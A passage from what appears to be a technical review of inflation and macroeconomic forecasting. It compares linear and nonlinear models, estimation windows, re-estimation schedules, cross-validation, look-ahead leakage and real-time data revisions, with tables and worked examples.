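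The sample ends in 2017, before the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. Most of the uncertain months come from a few episodes, mainly the early 1980s and 2008, so these estimates are less reliable than one would expect from 456 test months.

### One network with and without nonlinearity

Chi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about nonlinearity with data up to 2024. Each neuron in their network passes positive numbers through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives an ordinary ReLU, while a slope of 1 turns the whole network into a penalised linear regression. The researchers could therefore switch off the nonlinearity without changing anything else.

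The unemployment test described earlier included forecasts of the median and other percentiles, such as the 95th, a measure of how bad the outcome might be. The table shows how much each version reduced the loss from 2000 onwards, compared with always forecasting the historical percentile. The versions compared have a similar, fairly low degree of flexibility.

| Forecast | Network | Linear version |
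|---|---|---|
| Median | 6% | 7% |
| 95th percentile | 29% | 28% |

The standard errors are several times larger than the differences between the columns. Forecasts of unemployment a year ahead and of monthly industrial production were also nearly identical with and without nonlinearity.

The older and newer results agree at one month. With factors as inputs, the older study's relative RMSEs for unemployment were 0.935 for the linear model, 0.938 for kernel ridge regression and 0.932 for the forest. The studies differ at longer horizons, where the older one found large gains from nonlinearity. The newer study's network was small, with at most two layers of eight neurons, and its loss gave less weight to large errors. Forests and kernel methods may find year-ahead patterns that such a network misses, or those patterns may have been stronger before 2000. Neither result rules out the other,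 but a year-ahead gain from nonlinearity in unemployment now looks less certain than it did in 2020.

### How the inputs are prepared

Two researchers can give the same algorithm the same series and still get different forecasts if they transform the data differently. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ran penalised regressions on three versions of their data, each of which kept all the original information. The table gives relative RMSEs for inflation, with the same form of cross-validation throughout.

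| Inputs | Ridge, 1 month | Lasso, 1 month | Ridge, 12 months | Lasso, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original series and their lags | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.06 |
| All components of the series, with lags | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| All components of the series and lags together | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

At 12 months, ridge regression went from 29% worse than the autoregression to 8% better. Lasso's results change because it selects a few individual series in the first row and a few common movements in the others. The change for ridge is more surprising. For a given penalty and number of lags, ridge gives exactly the same forecast from the components as from the series if the components keep their original variances. The differences must therefore come from rescaling the components or from the penalties and lags that cross-validation chose. Rescaling matters because ridge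 shrinks low-variance inputs most. In the earlier two-series example, giving both components a variance of 1 would make ridge keep 67% of each coefficient, instead of 79% of one and 17% of the other.

Principal components computed from the series and their lags together also average over time. For a series that changes slowly, the first component of its last twelve values is close to their simple average. Researchers can supply such averages directly, as Goulet Coulombe does for the inflation network HNN.

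Adding the average of the lags as an input gives ridge regression no new information, but it makes the model favour smooth patterns of weights over erratic ones. Suppose the best forecast puts the same weight c on each of four lags. With only the lags as inputs, the penalty is proportional to 4c². If their average is a fifth input, the model can produce the same forecast with a weight of 0.8c on every input, and the penalty falls to 5 × 0.64c² = 3.2c². For weights that alternate between c and −c, the penalty stays at 4c² because the average doesn't help.

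Trees benefit more directly from moving averages. A tree needs only one split to apply a rule such as "inflation averaged above 3% over the last four quarters" if that average is an input. With only the four separate lags, it needs many splits, because a quarter at 5% can offset one at 1%. None of the 46 models in the US study used moving averages as inputs, so the study measures only the effect of components.

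### The same algorithm on two kinds of UK data

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, hold the algorithm fixed and change the information. They forecast monthly UK consumer price inflation 1 to 24 months ahead, for months from January 2007 to November 2024, and compare three forecasts:

- a seasonal ARIMA model of past inflation, chosen afresh at each origin from a set that includes Atkeson and Ohanian's one-year mean
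- XGBoost (boosted trees) on 36 macroeconomic and financial series
- XGBoost on statistics from the individual prices behind the index, about 90,000 a month.

The two XGBoost forecasts have the same ten-year window and tuning rule, so the difference between them reflects the data.

The trees can't use individual prices directly because the typical product stays in the sample for less than a year. For each of 11 spending categories, the researchers instead compute the share of prices that did not change, the average of the price changes and nine points of their distribution. With 12 monthly lags, this gives 11 × 11 × 12 = 1,452 inputs. A version with 29 statistics per category forecast slightly worse, probably because the extra inputs added more noise than information.

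Before 2020, the ARIMA model beat the price-based forecast at every horizon. After 2020, the price-based forecast did better at nearly every horizon, with the largest gains at long ones. Neither anticipated the 2021–22 rise in inflation 12 months ahead.

This comparison changes the algorithm as well as the data, since there is no XGBoost forecast from past inflation alone. A cleaner comparison combines forecasts, with weights that shift towards whichever has recently been most accurate. Chen and colleagues first checked that the macroeconomic forecast beat the ARIMA model significantly, either over the whole test or in some period of 6 to 12 months, at one or more horizons. They then added the price-based forecast to a combination of the other two. Adding it made no significant difference before 2020 but significantly improved the combination afterwards, and its weight peaked in 2023.

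The researchers' explanation is that large shocks make the distribution of price changes informative in a way that aggregate series don't capture. After 2020, the useful statistics were the centre and tails of that distribution and the calendar month, while the share of prices that changed contributed almost nothing. But that period contains only one large surge, so the evidence that price data generally help after large shocks comes from a single case.

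## Expanding and rolling estimation windows

Two forecasters can give their models the same series but different amounts of history. An expanding window starts at a fixed date and keeps every observation after it. A rolling window has a fixed length, R, and drops its oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. With forecast origin t, horizon h, predictors x and coefficients β, both estimates minimise

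Σ [y(s+h) − x(s)·β]²

The expanding window sums over s = 1, …, t−h, and the rolling window over s = t−h−R+1, …, t−h. In early 2020, a quarterly sample that starts in 1961 has more than 230 observations, while a 15-year rolling window has 60.

Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, note that macroeconomists mostly use expanding windows, which they call recursive, while finance researchers mostly use rolling ones. They suggest this is partly because financial series often have far more observations, so discarding some matters less. The choice of window also affects which significance tests a researcher can use.

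### Bias against variance

Suppose a forecaster uses the average of past inflation. Average inflation shifted by D points at some date, and each quarter's inflation varies around its average with standard deviation σ. If the window holds n quarters and a share w of them come from before the shift, the expected squared error is

σ² + (w·D)² + σ²/n

No forecaster can avoid the σ² term. The middle term is the squared bias from old data, and the last is the estimation variance, which shrinks as the window gets longer.

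Suppose inflation averages 4% for 80 quarters and 2% for the next 40, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The expanding-window average is (80 × 4 + 40 × 2) / 120 = 3.33%, which has a squared bias of 1.33² = 1.78 and an estimation variance of 4/120 = 0.03. A 40-quarter rolling average has no bias and a variance of 4/40 = 0.10. Adding the unavoidable error variance of 2² = 4 gives mean squared errors of 5.81 and 4.10, so the rolling average's RMSE is 16% lower.

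With no shift, the expanding window has the lower RMSE, but only by 0.8%. The two are equally accurate when

(2/3)²·D² + 0.033 = 0.10

which gives a shift of about 0.39 points. The calculation assumes that each quarter's deviation from the average is independent of the last. Inflation is persistent, so 40 quarters contain less information than that. If each quarter carries over 80% of the previous quarter's deviation, the break-even shift for a forecast two years ahead is closer to one point.

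Estimating a regression with k coefficients on n observations adds roughly k·σ²/n to its expected squared forecast error, where σ² is the variance of the regression error. An AR(4) has five coefficients including the constant, so estimating it on 40 quarters of data adds about 12% to its squared error, or 6% to its RMSE, even if nothing in the economy has changed.

### Choosing a window after a shift

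The obvious response to a shift is to use only the data that follow it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this need not be the best choice, because a few older observations may reduce the variance by more than they add to the squared bias. For the average in the example, with m quarters since the shift, the best share of old data is

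w = σ² / (2·m·D²)

unless that exceeds the share in the full sample, in which case the forecaster should use everything. With 40 quarters since a shift of half a point, w is 0.2, so the best window has 50 quarters, ten of them old. After a shift of two points, the best window contains practically no old data. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are also more useful if the noise increased after the shift, since the earlier observations are then the more precise ones.

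The formula needs the date and size of the shift, which forecasters have to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann compare five practical methods:

- Estimate the date of the shift and use only later data.
- Estimate the date, the size and the change in noise, then calculate how much old data to add.
- Try many starting dates, and keep the one with the smallest forecast errors over the latest part of the sample.
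- Forecast from every starting date and average the forecasts, giving more weight to those with smaller recent errors.
- Average the same forecasts with equal weights.

The last three methods can work without an estimated date. In simulations with 100 to 200 observations, the expanding window was best when nothing changed, and searching over starting dates or averaging with equal weights raised squared error by two or three per cent. When the dependence of a series on its own last value fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the expanding window was the worst method, and searching and equal-weight averaging were among the best.

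The second method uses the most theory but usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because it estimated the break dates poorly. With a large shift at observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 62. An error of that size adds 13 observations from the old regime to a sample that should contain only the 25 new ones.

### Combining the two forecasts

Clark and McCracken derive a simpler rule for a single shift: forecast once from all the data and once from the data since the shift, and average the two. In the example, with p quarters before the shift and m after it, the best weight on the expanding-window forecast is

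1 / [1 + p·m·D² / ((p + m)·σ²)]

At the break-even shift of 0.39 points, the weight is exactly one half. The table shows how much each approach's expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable 4, assuming the forecaster knows the date and size of the shift.

| Shift in average inflation | Expanding window | 40-quarter rolling window | Best single window | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 (120 quarters) | 0.03 |
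| 0.39 points | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 (60 quarters) | 0.07 |
| 1 point | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 (42 quarters) | 0.09 |
| 2 points | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 (41 quarters) | 0.10 |

Most of these differences are tiny compared with the unavoidable error of 4. The large loss comes from continuing to use all the data after a big shift.

Clark and McCracken also try a version that needs no date. It uses standard Bayesian formulas to move the rolling-window coefficients part of the way towards the expanding-window ones. For a simple average, the weight on the expanding window is t/(t + R), which is 120/160 = 75% in the example. The forecast is then 3%, which is closer to the expanding window's 3.33% than to the rolling window's 2%.

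In their simulations of stable series, a 40-observation rolling window had a squared error 5% to 8% higher than the expanding window's, while the cautious version's was at most 0.3% higher. When two coefficients shifted 20 observations before the first forecast, the rolling window's squared error was 8% to 13% lower than the expanding window's, and the cautious version's was 3% to 5% lower. A very short window helps only while a shift is recent. Over 40 forecasts in one simulated case, a 20-observation window reduced squared error by about 5% when the shift came 20 observations before the first forecast, but increased it by 1% when the shift came 40 before.

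### Gradual change and fading weights

Average inflation may also drift, with no single date to find. If it moves steadily by b points over a sample of T quarters, the average of the last R quarters lags behind by about b·R/(2T), and the error to minimise is

b²·R² / (4T²) + σ²/R

The best window is R = (2σ²/b²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). If average inflation falls smoothly from 4% to 2% over 120 quarters (b = −2, T = 120) and σ is still 2, the best window is about 31 quarters. The window should grow with the sample, but more slowly.

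Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove the same two-thirds rule for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. Because the constant in front of T^(2/3) is unknown, they choose the window from the data:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, use the full sample.
2. Otherwise, fit a regression to recent data that lets each coefficient follow a straight-line trend, and take its forecast.
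3. Pick the rolling window whose forecast is closest to that one.

On US data from 1960 to 2014, with forecasts from 1984 onwards, they compared this procedure with a fixed window of 40 quarters. The procedure often improved forecasts of output growth, by 1.3% to 7.7%, but hardly improved inflation forecasts at short horizons. Their tests suggest this is because the coefficients changed over time in the output equations, but much less in the inflation equations. The inflation equations forecast the difference between future and current inflation, so a lasting change in the level of inflation largely cancels out. It wouldn't cancel out in an equation that forecasts inflation itself.

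A forecaster can also keep all the data and give older observations less weight. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) find that the best weights are equal within each regime after a sudden shift and decline roughly exponentially with age when change is continuous. Bargman and colleagues compare Phillips curves using exponential weights with a half-life of ten years. They also drop data from before 1983, when the method for measuring US housing costs changed. Clark and McCracken keep earlier data by using a core CPI series that treats housing costs consistently.

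A ten-year half-life is fairly long. In the example with a two-point shift, the 80 old quarters would still carry 43% of the weight, and the forecast would be 2.86%. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, instead choose how quickly old data lose weight by minimising forecast errors, and report that this method performs well on 191 UK and US series.

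### The same models under both windows

In their tests on real data, Clark and McCracken keep the model fixed and vary the estimation window. They forecast 12 economic series one period ahead, using an expanding window and a rolling window of ten years (six for the exchange rate). The table gives RMSEs for seven of the series, relative to those from the expanding window.

| Target and model | Rolling, 1976–89 | Rolling, 1990–2003 | Cautious version, 1976–89 | Cautious version, 1990–2003 |
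|---|---|---|---|---|
| US core CPI inflation, AR(4) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| US unemployment (change), AR(12) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| US GDP growth, past growth and interest rates | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| US three-month interest rate (change), interest-rate spread | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Canadian GDP growth, AR(1) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| German GDP growth, AR(4) | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
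| UK GDP growth, AR(1) | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Across 12 series and both periods, the rolling window was more accurate than the expanding window in 10 of 24 cases. The cautious version was never more than 1% worse than the expanding window. For core inflation, the expanding window was better in both periods, even though inflation fell a great deal in the early 1980s. Testing for a shift and then using only the data after it was worse still, with relative RMSEs of 1.25 and 1.17.

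The forecast horizon probably explains part of the inflation result. A one-quarter-ahead forecast from an autoregression depends mostly on the latest readings and only slightly on the model's long-run mean. If the coefficient on the last value is 0.8, a mean that is 1.33 points too high raises the forecast by 0.27 points at one quarter, 0.79 at four and 1.11 at eight. Old data can therefore add little error one quarter ahead but much more a year or two ahead, and this test provides no evidence at those longer horizons.

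### Flexible models and the 1970s

Forecasters usually use expanding windows for flexible models because those models need more observations. If every leaf must hold at least five observations, each tree in a random forest can sort 60 quarters into at most 12 groups and 240 quarters into at most 48. With a 15-year window, Goulet Coulombe's inflation network would have only nine quarters, or one and a half of its six-quarter blocks, for deciding when to stop training. Medeiros and colleagues did use rolling windows for their forests, but those windows were long enough to keep the 1970s in the sample for many years.

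Keeping the 1970s in the estimation window raises both an autoregression's long-run mean and the highest inflation rate a tree can forecast. But the tree may then group some quarters from the 1970s with recent quarters that look similar but had much lower inflation.

Giving the model the date as an input can reduce this problem. In the example with a two-point shift, a tree with one cut, after quarter 80, forecasts 2%, the same as the 40-quarter rolling average, without the forecaster having to choose a window. But shifts are harder to date in real data. A forest also considers only some predictors at each cut, and the date will often not be among them. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* includes 100 time trends, which make a cut by date much more likely.

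### The windows in the Hemisphere Neural Network study

In the HNN study, Goulet Coulombe trains the networks on an expanding window that starts in the third quarter of 1961, with the date as an input. The two ordinary Phillips-curve regressions use a 15-year rolling window so that their coefficients can change over time. The study generally uses an expanding window, which would also apply to the AR(4), the benchmark for the relative errors.

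From 2008 to 2019, this arrangement probably helped the Phillips-curve regressions. US consumer prices rose by about 4% a year on average between 1961 and 2007, but by less than 2% a year over the following 12 years. The Phillips-curve regressions were fitted to the previous 15 years, so the inflation of the 1970s did not raise their forecasts as it did the AR(4)'s. Some of the networks' lead over the AR(4) may therefore be due to the AR(4)'s use of old data. The strong result for the ten-year mean, which also discards old data, is consistent with this.

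The short window also increased estimation error. A Phillips curve with a constant, a gap, and two lags each of inflation, oil prices and survey expectations has eight coefficients. If its relationships were stable, estimation error would add about 6% to its RMSE with 60 quarters of data, compared with about 2% with all the data from 1961 to 2007. This difference of four percentage points matters because the regression was among HNN's closest competitors.

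In 2021 the longer sample had the advantage. A 15-year window then began around 2006 and contained no long spell of high inflation. The networks' sample included the 1970s, and Goulet Coulombe writes that their forecasts for early 2021 followed a pattern very similar to that decade's, with a mild push from economic activity and then a large one from short-run expectations. The expectations component had been almost inactive since the early 1980s, so a network trained only on the previous 15 years could hardly have learned it. The other Phillips curves had such weak coefficients that their forecasts were often nearly flat.

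The estimation window can't fully explain the forecast errors of 2021, since the bounded Phillips curve failed because it relied on unemployment. The networks' gap estimates changed little when the sample ended in 2007 instead of 2019, which suggests that the estimates don't depend on a few late observations.

HNN and the Phillips-curve regressions differ in algorithm, inputs and estimation window. Also estimating the regressions on data from 1961 onward, with and without giving older data less weight, would show how much of HNN's lead in 2021 came from having the 1970s in its training data. Estimating HNN on only 15 years of data would be less useful, since a network that large would probably do badly on 60 quarters whatever its design.

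## How often models are re-estimated and re-tuned

The estimation window determines which observations go into a fit. The schedule determines when the next fit takes place, and until then the forecaster relies on old parameters. A forecaster can bring a model up to date in three ways:

- Updating the inputs: feeding the latest data into a model whose parameters stay the same.
- Re-estimating: fitting the parameters again on the enlarged sample.
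- Re-tuning: choosing the hyperparameters again, such as the number of lags, the tree depth or the penalty strength, and then re-estimating.

Updating the inputs can change a forecast substantially even if the model is not re-estimated. In the AR(1) from the earlier examples, with c = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, a rise in inflation from 2.5% to 6% raises the forecast for the next quarter from 2.5% to 5.3%. The size of that response still depends on the relationships estimated from the old sample.

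### What each operation costs

Goulet Coulombe trained 300 networks for his inflation model HNN in about an hour on a laptop, so the 50 networks used for one forecast take about ten minutes. The times below for the other two models are rough estimates for a few hundred rows of data.

| Operation | AR(4) | Random forest of 500 trees | Average of 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the inputs | Instant | Instant | Instant |
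| Re-estimate | One regression, well under a second | 500 trees, seconds | 50 training runs, about 10 minutes |
| Re-tune over 20 settings | 20 regressions, under a second | 20 forests, a minute or so | 1,000 training runs, over 3 hours |

The HNN test from 2008 to 2021 covers 55 quarters. Fitting the networks once a year takes a little over two hours for each inflation measure, and fitting them every quarter would take about nine hours. Re-tuning over 20 settings every quarter would take about a week.

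Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, pretrain a small network once on simulated series, which takes about 28 hours on a graphics processor. They then fine-tune it (adjust its parameters) for each monthly data release. Fine-tuning takes nine minutes, and the whole refresh takes less than 45 minutes, including simulating new training data. Their test has 305 monthly releases, so the refreshes take at most about nine and a half days of computing in total.

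### The schedules researchers use

Most researchers re-estimate their models more often than they re-tune them. At one extreme, *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) fits all its US inflation models from scratch every month but never changes the hyperparameters.

| Study and models | Re-estimated | Re-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Goulet Coulombe, HNN and the ordinary network | Every 4 quarters | Stopping point at each fit; layers and neurons fixed |
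| Goulet Coulombe, the HNN study's other models | Every quarter | Fixed or default settings |
| Goulet Coulombe, LGB+ study | Every 8 quarters | By cross-validation for ridge, kernel ridge and boosting |
| Agyekum and Obese | Every month | Never |
| Chi and colleagues | Every month | Once, on 1980–1999 |
| Chen and Wang | Every December | Once, on forecasts made from 2014 to 2018 |
| Chen and colleagues, UK inflation | Every month | Every month |
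| Carriero and colleagues, MACROCAST | Every monthly data release | Never |

In the HNN study, the schedule favours the benchmarks, because the autoregression and the Phillips curves can use up to three more quarters of data than the networks. HNN's lead therefore can't come from more recently estimated parameters. In the LGB+ study, Goulet Coulombe describes a single schedule for all models. If it also applies to the AR(4), that model's forecasts use parameters up to two years old, although an economist could easily re-estimate it every quarter.

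### What old parameters lose

For a regression, it is possible to calculate how much a delay matters. Suppose the sample has n quarters and one predictor with mean 0 and variance 1. In each of the next m quarters the predictor equals x and inflation is e points above the forecast. Re-estimating raises the forecast for another quarter with the same x by

m·(1 + x²)·e / [n + m·(1 + x²)]

With 234 quarters in the sample and four misses of 5 points each, re-estimating raises the forecast by only 0.08 points if the predictor is at its average, but by 1.1 points if it is four standard deviations above. Delaying re-estimation by a year therefore reduces a long-sample regression's accuracy very little in ordinary times, but can reduce it a good deal when conditions are extreme and stay that way. Delay also matters more for a short rolling window. With 40 quarters, the same four misses would raise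 a simple average by half a point.

Trees lose more, because their forecasts can't exceed the outcomes in their sample. In the forest of Agyekum and Obese, each leaf holds at least five months. The five highest inflation readings available at the end of 2020, mostly from 2008, averaged about 5%, so a forest fitted then could not have forecast much more than that. By March 2022 the five highest readings averaged about 7.6%. The forest, re-estimated every month, forecast 7.3% for three months later, and inflation turned out to be 9.0%. Monthly re-estimation thus raised the ceiling by more than two points, but the forest still did much worse than the random walk, which forecast 8.6%. (The paper dates this outcome to March 2022, but the random walk's forecast matches inflation in that month, so March must be the origin and June the outcome.)

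A network can forecast well with old parameters if its estimation sample contains an episode similar to the one being forecast. With parameters fitted on data up to the end of 2019 and only the inputs updated, both versions of HNN forecast annualised inflation above 4.5% from the last quarter of 2020 onwards. Adding the 2020–2021 data to the sample made the estimated output gap move less, because training then adjusted the parameters to reduce the very large error for the third quarter of 2020. Re-estimating the parameters could therefore have weakened the signal that made the forecasts good.

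When models are re-estimated infrequently, the timing also matters. The LGB+ study's unemployment forecast for the second quarter of 2009, one of its best, drew most heavily on the four quarters just before it. On an eight-quarter schedule counted from the start of the test, the model would have been re-estimated in exactly that quarter. Had the test begun one quarter later, the forecast would have used parameters fitted before the recession. However, some of the forecasts that the paper analyses in detail, possibly including this one, may come from extra fits outside the regular schedule. A housing-starts forecast for the third quarter of 2022 also gives weight to the quarter before it, which doesn't fit an eight-quarter cycle from the start of either test period.

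### Experiments that vary only the schedule

None of the macroeconomic studies in the table compares two schedules for the same model, so the direct evidence comes from forecasters of retail sales and other business series, who have to update thousands of forecasts at a time.

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, study models of a single series, the kind closest to an autoregression, using two large datasets of monthly and daily series. They argue that reselecting the model's form and re-estimating its parameters every period may be unnecessary, and that it raises costs and makes forecasts less stable.

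*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) covers ten machine-learning models, each fitted to many products at once, on two retail datasets. The schedules ranged from continuous updating to no re-estimation. Re-estimating less often kept accuracy about the same and required less computing. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) covers stability, meaning how little the forecast for a given date changes from one update to the next. Re-estimating less often did not reduce stability and sometimes improved it.

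These results apply only partly to inflation. A model fitted to thousands of products has so much data that one more week hardly changes it, and the regression example suggests the same for a long macroeconomic sample in normal times. But a retail dataset may contain nothing like the inflation surge of 2021, which is when a macroeconomic forecaster would expect the re-estimation schedule to matter. Re-estimating the model in the HNN study every quarter could test this, and would take only about nine hours of computing per target.

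### Choosing hyperparameters within the sample

Re-tuning requires scoring settings without data from after the forecast origin. Researchers hold out part of the estimation sample, fit the model on the rest with each setting, and compare the errors on the held-out part. The main methods differ in which part they hold out.

In random K-fold cross-validation, the researcher assigns each row of data at random to one of K groups, often five, and holds out one group at a time. With five groups, 96% of held-out quarters have at least one neighbouring quarter in the data used for fitting. Neighbouring rows share lags, which makes the held-out error too low, as with HNN's stopping point. If the target is average inflation over the next four quarters, the targets of neighbouring rows also share three of those quarters. The researcher then chooses trees that are too deep or penalties that are too weak.

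Cross-validation with random groups is reasonable for forecasts one period ahead if the model has enough lags to leave its errors uncorrelated over time. It is harder to justify at longer horizons, where errors overlap, though the damage may be modest in practice. In their 46-model comparison, which went up to 24 months ahead, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concluded that K-fold cross-validation was the best of the four tuning methods they tried. A likely reason is that it scores the settings on every episode in the sample.

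Blocked cross-validation holds out runs of consecutive periods, so fewer held-out rows have close neighbours in the fitting data. In HNN, held-out blocks of six quarters determine when training stops. This works well for forecasts one quarter ahead, but when the target is average inflation over four quarters, every row in a six-quarter block shares at least one quarter of its outcome with a row just outside the block, unless the neighbouring block is held out too. Dropping the three rows on each side of the block from the fitting data removes the overlap but leaves a smaller sample.

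Last-block validation fits the model on the earlier part of the sample and scores it on the most recent part. *A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data* (2026) tunes boosted trees and a neural network with this kind of split. The validation data come after the training data, as in real forecasting, so the method is valid even when errors are correlated or relationships drift. But it relies on a single stretch of history. For an origin in early 2020, a last block covering the 2010s contains only low and stable inflation, so it favours settings that make the model respond little to any predictor.

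A more thorough version makes successive forecasts through the validation period, refitting the model each time, as Chi and colleagues do for 1980–1999. Chen and colleagues repeat the exercise at every origin in their study of UK inflation and choose the setting with the lowest average absolute error over the latest 48 forecasts. Recomputing those forecasts would take 48 extra fits per setting at each of 215 origins, or about 10,000 for each horizon. But consecutive origins share almost all of their 48 forecasts, so the researchers make one series of forecasts per setting, store the errors and look up the latest 48. This takes fewer than 300 fits. The method still adapts slowly at long horizons. At 24 months, the latest 48 known errors come from forecasts made between two and almost six years earlier.

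A large search on past data can also pick a worse model. Chen and Wang first chose a transformer by varying only its training time, and then searched 192 configurations of a wider family. The second search chose the 12-month-block transformer described earlier, which had a lower validation loss than the first transformer (0.255 against 0.303) but a higher average relative RMSE in the test (0.987 against 0.926). The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because the validation loss averages standardised squared errors and the test score averages RMSE ratios. For their LASSO regression, the search chose the strongest penalty and the longest lag length on offer, so the best setting may lie outside the range they tried.

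Researchers also save time by leaving some settings untuned. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) uses three groups instead of five or ten, and fixes both the learning rate and the number of boosting steps. Such shortcuts can affect a comparison if they apply to only some of the models. In Agyekum and Obese's study, support vector regression was the least accurate of the eight models at the three-month horizon, with an RMSE of 1.12 percentage points against 0.81 for the random walk. It ran on near-default settings, and the two economists acknowledge that tuning could change the ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method can forecast inflation.

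### Random starting values

Averaging more networks reduces the variation from random starting values. If forecasts from single networks have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across starting values, the standard deviation falls to 0.29 points for an average of three networks and 0.07 for an average of 50. Chen and Wang average three networks. Goulet Coulombe averages 50 and reports that fewer than 40 are usually enough.

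Because of this variation, re-estimating a single network can change its forecast by 0.7 points in a typical case, even if the new data add no information. Starting each fit from the same random values removes some of this movement. When a researcher compares many settings with only a few networks each, the best-scoring setting wins partly because of lucky starting values, so its validation error is too low.

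### Outcomes that lie after the forecast origin

With direct forecasts, the researcher has to leave out the latest rows at each new fit because their outcomes haven't happened yet. For example, if the forecast origin is the fourth quarter of 2010 and the target is year-over-year inflation four quarters ahead, the researcher has to leave out the four rows from 2010, whose outcomes fall in 2011.

| Predictors from | Date of outcome | US inflation (approximate) | Usable at the origin? |
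|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 Q4 | 2010 Q4 | 1.2% | Yes, the last usable row |
| 2010 Q1 | 2011 Q1 | 2.1% | No |
| 2010 Q2 | 2011 Q2 | 3.4% | No |
| 2010 Q3 | 2011 Q3 | 3.8% | No |
| 2010 Q4 | 2011 Q4 | 3.3% | No, this is the value to forecast |

The mistake is easy to make in code. The researcher shifts the inflation column by four rows, then keeps every row with predictors dated before the origin. This lets in the rows from 2010 Q1 to 2010 Q3, which are also the most like the current quarter because they share many of its lags and moving averages.

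The leak lowers the measured error of a flexible model, such as a tree, much more than that of the AR(4) benchmark. Suppose a tree puts the current quarter in a leaf with five past quarters whose outcomes average 1.8%. It forecasts 1.8%, which is 1.5 points too low. If the three extra rows replace three of those quarters, and the remaining two also average 1.8%, the forecast rises to 2.6% and the error roughly halves. An AR(4) fitted to 194 quarters has five coefficients, so three more rows would raise its forecast by only about 0.1 points.

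The remedy is to date each row by its outcome and cut the sample on that date. Chi and colleagues define their validation and test periods this way, so their estimation sample ends earlier at longer horizons. Chen and Wang apply the rule to validation too, stopping their validation forecasts in December 2018 so that even the 12-month outcomes are known by December 2019, when they first fit the test models. Because each of their networks forecasts all horizons at once, they use only rows whose outcomes are all known. The last row in the December 2019 fit therefore has predictors from December 2018, even for forecasts one month ahead.

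The age of a model's estimation data depends on both the forecast horizon and the re-estimation schedule. With a four-quarter horizon and re-estimation every eight quarters, as in the LGB+ study, the newest outcome in the sample is seven quarters old just before the next fit, and the predictors paired with it are eleven quarters old.

A leak of this kind often shows up as errors that grow too little with the horizon. In the study by Agyekum and Obese, the random walk's RMSE rose from 0.81 at three months to 1.29 at six, while gradient boosting's rose only from 0.87 to 0.91. They state that each fit used only the observations available at the time, but not how they treated rows whose outcomes fell after the forecast date. The gain may be genuine, since a boosted model can forecast that high inflation will fall back, which a random walk never does. Re-running the six-month forecasts with the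 training sample cut off by outcome date would show whether it is.

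## Data revisions and other information from the future

Cutting the estimation sample by outcome date keeps future rows out of a fit, but the remaining rows can still contain figures that nobody had at the forecast origin, because statistical agencies revise their data for years. Some models also come with parameters that their developers fitted to data from the test period.

### Vintages and publication lags

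On 28 April 2022 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) announced that real GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first quarter. It revised the decline to 1.5% in late May and to 1.6% in late June. A forecaster working in mid-April had no BEA figure for that quarter. An economist who downloads the series today may get a different number again, because the BEA keeps revising the data.

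Dean Croushore and Tom Stark collected old vintages of US data in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) and showed that econometric results can depend on the vintage used. ALFRED, an archive run by the St. Louis Fed, stores every value of a series with the date it became public. A researcher can reconstruct the data a forecaster had on 15 March 2010 by taking the latest value published by that day for each past month.

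Series are also published with different delays. In a replay on quarterly data, a forecast dated to the fourth quarter of 2010 usually uses GDP for that quarter, which the BEA first published at the end of January 2011. A real forecaster could not have made the one-quarter-ahead forecast until a month into the target quarter. In their test of MACROCAST, the small pretrained network described earlier, Carriero and colleagues handle this by using each month's vintage with data up to the month before. If a series is a further month late, they repeat its last value, and if it is later still, they drop it.

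Revisions affect some series much more than others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates the seasonal adjustment of the CPI every year, but this hardly changes the year-over-year rate. It matters more for annualised monthly inflation, where a change of 0.05 percentage points in one month's rate becomes 0.6 points. Employment and GDP are revised more because their first estimates rely on incomplete surveys. Replaying past forecasts on revised data therefore tends to favour models with many inputs over an autoregression on the CPI. Carriero and colleagues cite Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2018), who found that macroeconomic variables predict bond returns much less well when real-time data replace revised data.

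### Hindsight in the output gap

By contrast, using the revised output gap helps the Phillips-curve benchmark. The gap depends on an estimate of sustainable output, which economists can make much more accurately once they have seen what happened next.

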